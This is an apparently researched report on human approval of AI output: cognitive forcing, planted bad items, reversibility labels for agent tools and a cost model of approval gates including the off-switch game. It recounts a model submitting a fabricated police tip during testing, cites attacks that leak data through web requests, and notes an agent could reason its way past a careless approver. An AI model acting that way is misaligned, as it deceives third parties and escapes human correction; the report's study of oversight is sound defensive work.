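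The benefit depended partly on how much people enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. The two groups gained about equally on the easier part of the task, picking the ingredient.

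Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants disliked the forcing designs, though their ratings were milder than that suggests. On a five-point scale, they rated the designs somewhat more complex than ordinary explanations (2.95 against 2.64) but were almost as willing to use the system frequently (3.62 against 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance). The participants who most liked a system tended to do worse when its AI was wrong, so a company that chooses its approval screen by user satisfaction could end up with one that helps users catch very few of the AI's mistakes. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told the magazine that people usually abandon systems that demand mental effort in routine decisions, though professionals may accept them when the stakes are high.

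Later trials have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed most clearly among people low in need for cognition.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing on AI-written plans, which are closer to a candidate rule. In the study, 214 people reviewed plans for five writing tasks and the drafts based on them. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Depending on their group, participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, considered what would happen if its most important step changed, did both, or did neither.

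People who examined the assumptions missed fewer errors than people who considered changes, but neither group differed reliably from the control group, which did no exercise. The paper's abstract is therefore misleading in stating that the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had about half the control group's odds of an accurate verdict. But that analysis also reversed the difference between tasks with and without errors, so the outcome may have been coded backwards. Participants found doing both exercises the most helpful, although it did not reliably improve their verdicts.

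Approval can also become routine when rejecting a rule is tedious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. An approval screen that lets people accept a rule with one click but requires a written reason to reject it will probably have the same effect. Similarly, *AI Watchdog* cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

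### Changing how requests look

People stop noticing a warning that always looks the same, so designers have tried varying its colours, layout or movement. In a field experiment that Vance and colleagues reported in 2018, people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their phones. They heeded the warnings less and less over three weeks, but the decline was much slower when the warnings kept changing, and people still heeded those fairly often at the end. Three weeks is a rather short test, since an approver might work at the same approval step for years.

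Changing a request once is different from varying it continually. *A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support* (Douthit, Musser and colleagues, 2020) compared 19 weeks of data before and after one hospital alert got a new format, and found more alert fatigue after the change. A prominent format may also become less effective if it is used for everything. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, 15 clinicians who received alerts accepted more intrusive ones for more serious risks.

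Varying the display is easy, though approvers may be irritated when they have to search for a button that has moved. A varied display can get them to look at a request but can't help them understand it. No one seems to have tested varied displays on approvals of AI output.

### Planting known bad items

Airport X-ray machines can insert a stored image of a gun or knife into the picture of a passenger's bag, a practice called *threat image projection*. The software immediately shows screeners whether they caught or missed the fake threat. Supervisors get a catch rate for each screener, and screeners see threats more often than they otherwise would.

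Laboratory research gives some reason to expect this to help. Wolfe and colleagues, who had first measured how often people miss rare targets, reported in 2007 that several attempts to remove the effect failed. A short burst of practice with common targets and immediate feedback did work, and people then kept finding more of the rare targets that followed.

Anthropic planted one dangerous command in each tester's session, and Buçinca, Ghosh and Yan built known errors into their experiments, all to measure people's judgment. Nobody seems to have spent weeks planting bad items among real AI approvals, telling approvers what they missed, and checking whether they improved.

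Suppose one real request in 1,000 is bad, and an organisation plants one bad request for every 50 real ones. Approvers have 2% more to read, and bad requests become about 21 times as common. But they still make up only about 2% of the total, and people in Wolfe's first experiment missed 30% of targets when targets were present 1% of the time. Planting more bad requests would probably work better but would take more of the approvers' time.

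The planted items have to resemble real mistakes, or approvers will learn to recognise the fakes. For an insurer, a good one would be a sensible-looking denial rule that lacks an obvious exception. The software must prevent a planted rule from taking effect, even if somebody approves it. It should also reveal the test as soon as the approver answers, so that nobody dismisses a real danger as another exercise.

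### Asking a second person

AWS suggests approval by several reviewers for some high-risk actions, but gives no evidence that several reviewers catch more errors than one. The best evidence on whether a second person checks independently comes from hospitals. In a study published in 2021, Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give medicines to children at a hospital that required two nurses to check many of the drugs. The nurses nearly always did the second check but very rarely did it independently. Usually one nurse had already told the other something that could influence the check, such as the dose to expect. Errors were no less common with these shared checks than when one nurse checked alone.

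When nurses chose to double-check a drug that didn't require it, errors were less frequent and less serious. The study was observational, so the nurses who volunteered may simply have been more careful. It is good evidence that when a rule requires two people to check, both can sign even though only one has really checked. The study did not examine AI, but an approver who sees a colleague's name beside "approved" is in much the same position as the second nurse.

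An organisation can keep one approver from copying the other by hiding each decision until both have answered. It can also plant faulty rules to test whether the second approver adds anything. If each approver misses 40% of the planted rules and 35% still get past both, the second approver is stopping only five more in every 100, at roughly twice the labour. The cause could be copying or shared blind spots, and choosing a second approver from a different department might help with the latter.

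### Letting approvals lapse

An expiry date forces someone to review a decision that everyone has stopped noticing, which is especially useful for standing permissions that grew out of habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that software should not treat repeated clicks on "allow" as evidence that the user wants the same decision in future, because the clicks may reflect fatigue or a deadline. If Codex proposes a permission based on such clicks, a renewal date at least gives the user another chance to refuse.

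Vanderbilt's informatics team reviews each alert once or twice a year, and Liu and colleagues describe monthly meetings about alerts with low acceptance rates, but nobody has measured what these reviews add. Renewals can also become routine. An insurer with 200 active rules and a six-month expiry date would have about eight renewals a week, nearly all of them uneventful. Renewals would be easier to judge if the approver saw only what had changed since the last approval, such as the number of matching claims or successful appeals. A change to a rule's wording or to the data it uses should trigger a new approval immediately.

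Rules that have stopped matching anything also need attention, but a review that starts with the biggest nuisances will overlook them. Clickbusters, for example, ranked alerts by how often they appeared, with extra weight for interruptions that staff dismissed, so an alert that no longer appeared came last. A rule that stops matching may be obsolete or broken. Suppose the insurer adds an exception for burst water mains, and a clerk later renames the field that the exception reads. The exception stops matching, and the denial rule starts rejecting the claims that the exception used to protect.

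### A gate for the water-damage rule

The insurer could combine several of these remedies, though nobody has tested the combination. Automatic checks would first discard badly formed or duplicate rules, and each manager would then receive at most five rules a week. The limit of five is a guess, which the insurer should adjust as it learns how well managers review them.

Before seeing the water-damage rule, the manager would decide 20 claims with the outcomes hidden. These would be the 12 that handlers paid despite both features and eight that they refused. The software would then show the rule and the claims where the rule's result differed from the manager's decision. This turns the impact check into a form of cognitive forcing. At five minutes a claim, the exercise would take 100 minutes, or about 12 seconds for each of the 480 claims the rule would decide in its first year.

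A colleague from another department would do the same exercise without seeing the manager's answers. Either of them could edit or reject the rule as easily as approve it. The approval would expire on a set date. About one rule in 10 would be planted.

AWS recommends logging who reviewed each request, when it arrived, when the reviewer answered and what they decided. With those logs and the planted rules, an auditor could largely measure whether approval has become routine.

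| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on planted bad rules | Whether approvers notice known flaws | Real flaws may be subtler |
| Rejection rate on known good rules | Whether approvers refuse too much | Approvers may remember an old rule |
| Time per decision | Approvals too quick for anyone to have read the evidence | A file can be open while nobody reads it |
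| Share edited or rejected, by approver | Someone who accepts everything | Better drafts also lower the share |
| Planted rules that pass both approvers | Whether the second approver adds anything | A small sample proves little |
| Share of claims decided without a new approval | How much of the work nobody looks at | Some of it may not need a look |

The auditor should read the first two measures together. Yan took a similar approach, also reporting the share of required actions that participants let through, which was 94% in the group that approved every action.

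Figures for individual managers will be imprecise. A manager who reviews 250 rules a year, 25 of them planted, and catches 20 has a measured catch rate of 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 93%. The auditor should pool the results for all managers and use individual figures only to decide where to look more closely. The insurer should not turn these figures into targets, because a manager who has to reject 5% of rules can easily do so by rejecting harmless ones. It should use time per decision to find decisions that were too fast, not to make managers work faster, as Cigna reportedly did with its doctors. If managers still miss most of the planted rules, the insurer should stop treating their approval as a safeguard and limit what any learned rule can do to a claim.

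## Whether a system can tell beforehand what can be undone

Limits on what a learned rule can do to a claim work only if someone can tell in advance which actions people can undo. The same is true of any policy that lets an agent take reversible actions without asking. If a system wrongly labels an action as reversible, the action goes ahead without review and nobody can repair the result. The opposite mistake leads to an unnecessary approval request.

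### A label for every tool

In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi published Reversibility Classes, a five-level scheme for the tools agents use, such as functions that edit files or send messages.

| Level | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put everything back exactly | Act, then tell someone |
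| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effects or make up for them | Never act without explicit permission |

An action counts as R1 only if it meets three requirements. A full record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever the agent acts for must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A hospital's log of old prescriptions, for example, meets the first requirement, but a nurse who can read the log may have no right to change a prescription, and the patient may already have taken the drug.

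An action with several effects takes the level of the worst one, and a tool that nobody has classified counts as R4. The scheme can assign a lower level to particular uses of a tool, but only if the use matches a specific safe form. A database command that begins with "SELECT" normally only reads data, but beginning that way is not enough to qualify, because the command can also call a function that changes something. An organisation can lower a private file edit to R1 by saving a copy first, but the edit returns to its original level if the software cannot confirm that the copy exists. Saving a copy never lowers the level of a disclosure.

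Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools that connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. They put 333 in R0. They labelled 115 of the other 203 irreversible and only 31 restorable.

### Whether the labels are right

MCP already lets a tool's maker attach hints, for example that the tool only reads, can destroy data or deals with the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their levels for the 481 tools they could compare. The result differed from their own label for 118 of them, about a quarter. The translation never produced R2, because the hints cannot express something like a refund.

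For 61 tools, the difference determined whether the agent would need approval. Under the hints, 20 of these tools would have run without the approval that the labels required, and 41 would have needed approval that the labels did not require. Nobody has established whether the hints or the labels were right, so the 118 disagreements are not known to be errors.

Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 labels, rated 148 and gave 75 of them the same level as the draft. This agreement of about 51% would measure the labels' accuracy only if Sufi's ratings were correct. Sufi is one of the scheme's two authors and made 139 of the ratings by approving an AI's proposals in batches. At least one AI suggestion was wrong, because it treated a browser search tool as harmless and overlooked an option that writes the results to a file. Some disagreements also came from different readings of the scheme, such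 as whether to count the chance that an outsider would notice a change.

The sample was also unrepresentative, since it included every R1 and R2 tool but only a tenth of the R0 tools. Weighting each level by its share of the 536 tools would raise the match rate from 51% to about 74%, though neither figure measures accuracy.

In 67 of the 73 disagreements, Sufi chose a higher level than the draft. Of the 31 tools labelled R1, Sufi agreed about one and put the other 30 at levels where an agent would have to ask. R1 is the only level at which an agent changes something without asking first, so mistakes there are especially dangerous. An organisation that adopts such a list should run its own test of the undo procedure for each R1 tool.

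### What the labels stop

Waghmare and Sufi also applied the scheme to 2,158 recorded runs of agents that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A simple rule requiring approval before every action that writes something would have stopped the agent at 18 of those actions, while their own method would have stopped it at all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, their method would have requested approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simple rule.

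Once the agent has read any data during a session, their method treats any action that could send data to an unapproved destination as R4. This includes opening a web page, because a web address can carry stolen text to whoever runs the site. All 11 additional catches came from this treatment of web pages. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web visits as ordinary reading, their method caught 18 of the 29, the same number as the simple rule, with four fewer requests on harmless runs. In these runs, the additional catches came from tracking possible leaks, and the five levels alone added almost nothing.

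The result also leaves out another 18 successful attacks, which Waghmare and Sufi could not link to a single action. An approval request would have appeared at each of the 29 actions it does cover, but a tired approver could still have let some of them through.

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai and colleagues put fetching a web page and reading a file in the safest of their four classes because neither changes anything that would later need undoing. That is correct if the only concern is restoring the earlier state. But a web request can also send a customer's medical record to a stranger, and that disclosure can't be undone. A system that checks only whether an action changes something will miss this kind of harm.

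### Searching for a way back

Just before an agent acts, software can also look for a way to undo the action. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this for customer-service agents. A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed. Before the agent changes anything, the program uses these notes and the current database to build an *inverse sequence*, a list of steps that would undo the agent's actions, starting with the latest.

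Each undo step gets a score between 0 and 1. Let *w* be the author's confidence in the note about that step:

- An exact inverse scores *w*.
- An undo that works only under some condition scores *w* if the condition holds now, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensation scores *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss reflects something like a cancellation fee.
- An action that uses up something irreplaceable, or sends something to an outsider, scores 0.

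The score for the whole sequence is that of its weakest step, and the program blocks the agent if this is below 0.80.

Suppose an airline agent adds a bag to a booking, moves the customer to a later flight and then tries to email a travel certificate. The types of undo here follow Kang and colleagues' examples, but the numbers are invented. Removing the bag depends on a condition that currently holds, so it scores 0.99. Changing the flight back costs the customer a fare difference, with a loss of 0.10 and a confidence of 0.95, so it scores

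0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855.

After two actions, the sequence scores 0.855, the lower of 0.99 and 0.855, and the agent may proceed. A certificate cannot be recalled once emailed, so emailing it scores 0, which lowers the whole sequence to 0, and the program blocks the email. If the fare difference had a loss of 0.20, the flight change would score 0.76 and the program would have stopped the agent one step earlier.

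Scoring a sequence by its weakest step makes it easy to see why the program blocked something, but ignores how losses add up. Ten flight changes that each score 0.855 still score 0.855 together, even though the customer might pay ten fare differences. POLAR adds up the losses, but only to choose among ways back that have already passed the check.

The program also never tries the undo steps, which Kang and colleagues describe as a hypothesis about recovery, not proof that it would work. If whoever wrote the notes forgot that a tool also emails the customer, the program could give an irreversible action a high score and approve it.

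### Where POLAR helped and where it got in the way

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. The average task reward, which measures whether the agent handled the customer's request correctly, rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of these gains, of 0.11 to 0.18, came from weaker models on airline tasks. The two strongest models scored 0.07 and 0.12 lower on airline tasks with POLAR than without it.

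On retail tasks, reward fell for five of the six models, by as much as 0.24. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered orders because they have effects outside the database, but customers who request them want those effects. A hard rule against irreversible actions poorly suits work that consists largely of carrying out such requests. Telecom results were mixed, with gains for three models.

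Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding ways to undo actions. In one test, Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses. Its airline notes contain none, so the program blocked nearly every change the agent proposed. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests, so a program that refused almost everything might have done just as well. Reward also doesn't measure harm, and nobody checked how many of the 1,745 blocked actions would have hurt anyone.

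### Saving the old state first

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) relies less on prediction. Its agents repair faults in cloud services and may take only actions that the system can undo. When an agent tries to delete a file, the software moves the file to a backup location instead. It blocks any destructive action for which it has no such substitute.

The agents work in *transactions*, groups of up to 20 commands that the system either keeps or undoes as a whole. The system records the starting state, runs the commands and then measures the fault's severity as a weighted count of alerts, broken service commitments and lost capacity. If the severity is no higher than before, the system keeps the changes. Otherwise it undoes them in reverse order.

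The severity after a transaction can therefore never exceed the severity at the start, because every transaction either ends no worse than it began or returns to where it began. This proof assumes that each undo is exact and that only one agent at a time can make changes. It also covers only the states between transactions. In one of Chen, Pan and colleagues' examples, a bad repair raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then 30 before the system returns it to 15. This counts as no change in the proof, even if customers couldn't use the service in the meantime. The system would also keep a repair that corrupted customers' records without setting off an alert.

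In a test of 13 simulated faults using GPT-4o, the full system fixed nine. A version that retried without first undoing its failed attempt fixed three, and a version with only one attempt fixed two. The test is small and the model is old, but the gap is large enough to suggest that undoing a failed attempt helps the next one succeed. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult, particularly when an application keeps its own state or interacts with outside systems.

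Zhai and colleagues tested undo for a different purpose, letting users change their minds while an agent is working. Suppose an agent has booked an indoor dinner and the user now wants an outdoor barbecue. Their program finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and that the agent cannot exactly undo. It returns to the point just before that action, compensates for what it can and replans the rest. In 1,008 runs across several methods, the program's results were about as good as those from starting over (3.07 against 3.17 on a five-point scale). It discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, compared with 11.41 for starting over.

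The tools in these runs were simulated and came with correct labels, so the experiment shows only what an agent can do with such labels, not whether it could get them. Zhai and colleagues also point out that a better model cannot unsend an email. Somebody has to change the tools to make more actions reversible, for example by having the agent save drafts.

### Why undo fails

An action correctly labeled reversible can stop being reversible before anyone tries to undo it, often because someone else has changed the same thing. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer edit it too, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the second writer's work in all eight tests. The restored file matched the saved copy exactly, so a check that compared only those two versions would have passed.

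A more careful program restored the copy only if nobody had edited the file since. It protected the second writer's work but left the agent's mistake in place. A third program merged the versions, which removed the mistake and kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits affected the same line, it left the decision to a person. In Git, the version-control system most programmers use, a command meant to undo the agent's latest saved change instead removed a colleague's newer change from the history and left the agent's in place.

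Undo also fails if nobody saved the old state. In Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, an update took effect before the tool reported back, so a later command to cancel it did nothing. They could restore the old value only because they had copied it first. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and all three browsers lost unsaved text from a more elaborate editor, so no single label for "close tab" could be right in every case. When the software could not make a backup before a file edit, the scheme raised the edit to R4 and withheld it, which is the safe response.

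Some actions can be undone only for a limited time. According to miclchen, Gmail lets a user cancel an email for 30 seconds, and Google Calendar keeps deleted events for 30 days. A manager who checks an agent's work once an hour can usually restore a deleted event but can almost never cancel an email. A label should therefore include the deadline for undoing the action, and the organisation should compare that deadline with how long its staff take to notice mistakes.

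An agent that puts confidential salary figures in a calendar invitation can cancel the invitation, but an outside recipient may already have read the figures. Often nobody can find out whether this has happened, so the cautious assumption is that outsiders have read whatever they received.

In other cases the agent does not know whether there is anything to undo. An agent might order a payment and lose its connection before the confirmation arrives. If it tries again, the customer may pay twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with two small open models and three recovery methods. The agents completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered correctly in 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simply trying again duplicated an effect in 53% of trials.

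A standard remedy is to attach a reference number to each request so that the receiving system can ignore a repeat. Agents recovered every time without duplicates in the three tasks where the receiving system supported this, but the number made no difference in the others. Sah and colleagues found a similar gap between ordinary success and recovery with commercial models, so the problem is not limited to small models.

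### The false tip in Philadelphia

A small case from July 2026 involved several of these problems. Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model filled in the tip form and claimed to recall someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

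Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July and that the Philadelphia police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. The police then found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and they called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

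The ban on destructive submissions did not stop the tip, probably because submitting a tip form deletes nothing. Under Reversibility Classes, deliberately sending information to an outsider is classed as R4, so the model would have needed permission. Labelling the action by who it reaches would have worked better here than by what it destroys.

The spam filter limited the harm from the mistake, but nobody could have counted on that beforehand. If a detective had read the tip in July, deleting it in October would not have recovered the hours spent on it or helped anyone the police had questioned because of it. Whether the tip was reversible depended on events at the police department that neither the model nor Anthropic could see, and it took 81 days for anyone there to learn there was something to undo.

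### Switching off a rule

Staff can disable a learned rule with one click, but this does not reverse the decisions already made under it. Suppose the insurer's manager discovers in September that the water-damage rule, active since June, ignores burst water mains, and switches it off. The active rules are now the same as in May, but the 120 customers whose claims the rule denied still have not been paid. Restoring a backup of the rules, like those that Agent Gym makes before each change, would not help them either.

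The denials meet the first two of the three requirements for exact restoration, because the insurer has the old claim files and the authority to reopen them. They fail the third because the customers received their letters and acted on them. Some borrowed money for repairs, and others lived with a wet floor until mould appeared. The insurer can pay them now and add compensation, so the denials are compensable at best.

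Since an action takes the level of its worst effect, a rule should take the level of the worst action it can trigger. The denial rule is therefore at least R2, however easy it is to disable. A rule that only adds a note to the file for a handler to read might be R1. An approval screen that labels every rule "reversible" because it can be switched off would mislead the manager about whether its effects can be undone.

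### Finding and repairing the decisions

To repair the damage, the insurer first has to find the 120 claims, and for that it needs records from the time of each decision. Searching today's files for denied claims with both features would wrongly include claims that handlers denied before June. It would also miss claims where the plumber's report arrived after the denial, because those files no longer match the rule.

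| What the system records | Why the insurer needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the rule behind each decision | Someone may have changed 60 days to 90 in July |
| Every other rule that matched | Another rule might have denied the claim anyway |
| The claim's data at that moment | Later documents can hide the match |
| Everything that followed, such as letters, payments and premium increases | Each one needs its own reversal or compensation |
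| Later changes to the claim and who made them | Reopening the claim must not erase a settlement |
| Deadlines, such as the last day to appeal | The insurer may have to extend them |
| Any later rule that used the decision as evidence | That rule may repeat the mistake |

These records will probably be in several systems, because one program decides the claim, another sends the letter and a third sets next year's premium. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier, which every system would store with each change it makes for that task. A search for a denial's identifier would then also find the letter and the premium increase. The proposal is part of a research agenda, and it is still an open problem how to undo one agent's work across different systems without disturbing another agent's.

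Next the insurer has to decide what should have happened. Before the rule existed, handlers denied 97% of these claims, so they would have denied about 116 of the 120 and paid four. But the old decisions may have been biased, so they are a poor standard for the repair. Paying all 120 would be quick and generous, but some of the claims may be invalid. A better option is for handlers to decide each claim again, starting with those that involve a burst main.

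Suppose an insurer wrongly denied 15 claims, and one of the customers has already won an appeal. The insurer should leave that settlement alone, just as a file-recovery program should leave a colleague's later edit alone. It owes the other 14 customers their original claims plus compensation for the harm caused by the delay. If the payment program loses its connection halfway through, a reference number for each claim lets it try again without paying anyone twice.

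The 120 denials also remain in the store of closed claims, so the next search for patterns could produce the same rule again. The insurer has to mark the automatic denials so that the search ignores them, and keep a record of why it switched the rule off. It should also look for rules that the denials have shaped indirectly. For example, a rule that sends customers with a previous denial for extra checks would penalise the same people a second time.

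Some effects leave no record, so the insurer cannot trace them. A customer who heard from a neighbour that the insurer rejects new policyholders may never have filed a claim. Handlers who watched the rule deny 120 claims may have become more suspicious of the next one. The insurer can limit these effects by capping how many claims a new rule may decide before someone investigates the results. At 40 claims a month, a cap of 20 would stop the water-damage rule after about two weeks, leaving 20 customers to contact instead of 120.

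## What a gate costs and when it is worth having

In the approval exercise for the water-damage rule, a manager and a colleague each spend 100 minutes on one candidate rule. The insurer pays for that time whether the rule is good or bad, and it loses more whenever they reject a rule that would have worked. An approval gate is worth having only if the harm it prevents is greater than these losses.

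### The gate inequality

The comparison needs six quantities, measured per candidate rule:

- *q*, the chance that the rule is bad
- *d*, the catch rate
- *L*, the loss from a bad rule before someone finds it and reverses what they can
- *f*, the chance that the approvers reject a good rule
- *B*, the value of a good rule
- *h*, the cost of review and delay

Without a gate, the insurer activates everything and can expect (1 − *q*) × *B* − *q* × *L* from each rule. With a gate, it keeps only a share 1 − *f* of the good rules, suffers only a share 1 − *d* of the bad ones, and pays *h* every time. The gate therefore pays when

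*q* × *d* × *L* > *h* + (1 − *q*) × *f* × *B*.

To use invented figures, suppose 5% of candidate rules are bad, the approvers reject 10% of the good ones, and a good rule is worth $5,000 in its first year. Review and delay cost $150, which roughly covers 200 minutes of work at $36 an hour and a two-day wait. The gate then costs

150 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 5,000 = $625 per rule.

About three quarters of this comes from rejected good rules, so an insurer that counted only review and delay would greatly underestimate the cost.

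| Loss from a bad rule | Catch rate | Loss prevented | Cost of gate | Expected loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 80% | $800 | $625 | $200 |
| $20,000 | 13.6% | $136 | $625 | $864 |
| $2,000,000 | 13.6% | $13,600 | $625 | $86,400 |

If a bad rule costs $20,000, the gate saves money only when reviewers catch more than 62.5% of bad rules. It is worth having at a catch rate of 80% but not at 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands. The testers judged commands, not rules, so their figure is only an illustration.

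The last row describes a rule that could do $2 million of irreversible damage, perhaps by refusing emergency repairs. The weak gate is well worth having, since it saves more than 20 times its cost, but it gives little protection because it still leaves an expected loss of $86,400 per rule. With these figures, the insurer should not activate such rules. Even with the gate, each candidate rule would lose the insurer about $82,000 on average, and approvers would have to catch about 96% of the bad rules for activating the rest to be better than activating none. Waiting also has option value if the insurer can learn more about the rules in the meantime.

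Limiting the damage can work better than approval. If the insurer pauses each new rule after 20 claims to investigate it, instead of discovering the problem after 120, the $20,000 loss might fall to about $3,300. This reduces the expected loss per rule by $833, slightly more than the 80% gate does. It also rejects no good rules, although the investigation costs something. With this cap on claims, the gate would reduce the expected loss by only $133 per rule and would no longer pay for itself. A cap is much less useful if the first claim can cause most of the damage.

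The result also depends on whose losses count. A wrongly denied claim saves the insurer money unless the customer appeals or sues, so *L* could be negative in the company's accounts. A gate that is worth having for customers may then look like a waste to the company that pays for it, which is a reason for the law to require one.

### When bad rules become rare

With a catch rate of 80% and a loss of $20,000, the gate saves more than it costs only if more than about 4% of candidate rules are bad. As the system gets better at drafting rules, the gate may stop being worthwhile, even if the approvers are just as careful.

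*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how AI reviewers respond to this kind of break-even point. The reviewers could check a draft line by line, and their instructions counted each check as three minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking everything took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if the chance of an error was above 4.5% (27 minutes out of 600). Across 540 separate sessions, the reviewers almost always checked either every line or none, switching near the break-even point. This is sensible if the stated error rate is right, but an organisation that gives its reviewer too low a rate may get no checking.

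Reviewing every action or none makes less sense when mistakes lead to more mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a model in which unreviewed errors spread through later actions. In one example, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions, even though the expected harm from an unreviewed action is only a third of the cost of reviewing it. The model is conceptual and uses no data, but it fits learned rules reasonably well because the denials a bad rule produces can become evidence for the next rule.

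### The off-switch game

Without *h*, the gate inequality is a simple case of a well-known result about whether a machine should let a person stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the person allows good actions and stops bad ones.

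Suppose an action is equally likely to gain the person 10 or cost 8. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. Proposing it to someone who never makes a mistake is worth 5, because half the time the person gains 10 and otherwise nothing happens. If the person decides wrongly 30% of the time, waiting is worth

0.5 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 8 = 2.3.

At an error rate of 50%, waiting is worth only 0.5, and the robot would do better to act. Acting becomes the better choice at an error rate of about 44%. In this example, the advantage of waiting over acting is exactly *q* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *q*) × *f* × *B*.

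For the general case, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the robot's belief about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

Δ is the advantage of waiting for the person's decision over the better of acting and switching off. E[π′] measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its true value rises, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the person overrules what the robot would have done alone. The robot gains more by waiting when it is less sure, and less when the person's answers have little to do with whether the action is good. If the person approves everything, E[π′] and Pr(*C*) are both zero for any action the robot expects to be good, so it gains nothing by waiting. The paper's extreme case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

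An agent could misuse this reasoning to bypass an approver it considers careless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot certain of its own judgment has no incentive to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. They warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, when people are imperfect, an agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The insurer should therefore decide for itself when a gate is worthwhile and enforce it with software outside the agent.

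The original game also leaves out the cost of asking. *The Oversight Game* (2025) includes costs of this kind and extends the game to repeated choices between acting and asking, but it assumes that both sides have full information. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, drops that assumption, so that only the person knows their own priorities and only the machine knows how safe its proposal is. In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot detects that a shelf bracket is about to give way. Fetching an item from that shelf would be worth −840 to the operator, compared with +430 if the shelf were sound. The operator cannot see the bracket and believes there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so fetching the item looks worth

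0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49.

If the operator learns nothing from being asked, they will naturally approve. The robot predicts this and avoids the loss of 100 from asking, and the load falls. If both understand that the robot asks only after finding a hazard, the request serves as a warning. Asking is then worthwhile if the robot estimates more than about a 12% chance (100/840) that the operator's priorities would favour stopping.

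By the same logic, when a gate holds every item, the approver learns nothing about an item from the fact that it was held. An insurer could make its requests more informative by sending managers only selected rules and explaining why it selected each one. Tong gives a mathematical argument, not evidence about people. In Yan's experiment, people who saw only the actions a model had passed on to them did not stop more of the unrequested ones.

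### How a new gate can weaken an old one

The catch rate is fixed in the inequality, but it may fall as requests increase. Suppose a manager reviews five important rules a week, catches 80% of the bad ones, and prevents an expected $4,000 of losses. The insurer then asks the same manager to review 20 minor rules a week, each of which would cost $2,000 if bad, and the manager's catch rate drops to 50% for all rules. The new reviews prevent an expected $1,000 of losses a week, but the old ones now prevent only $2,500. The insurer pays for 20 more reviews a week and prevents $500 less in losses.

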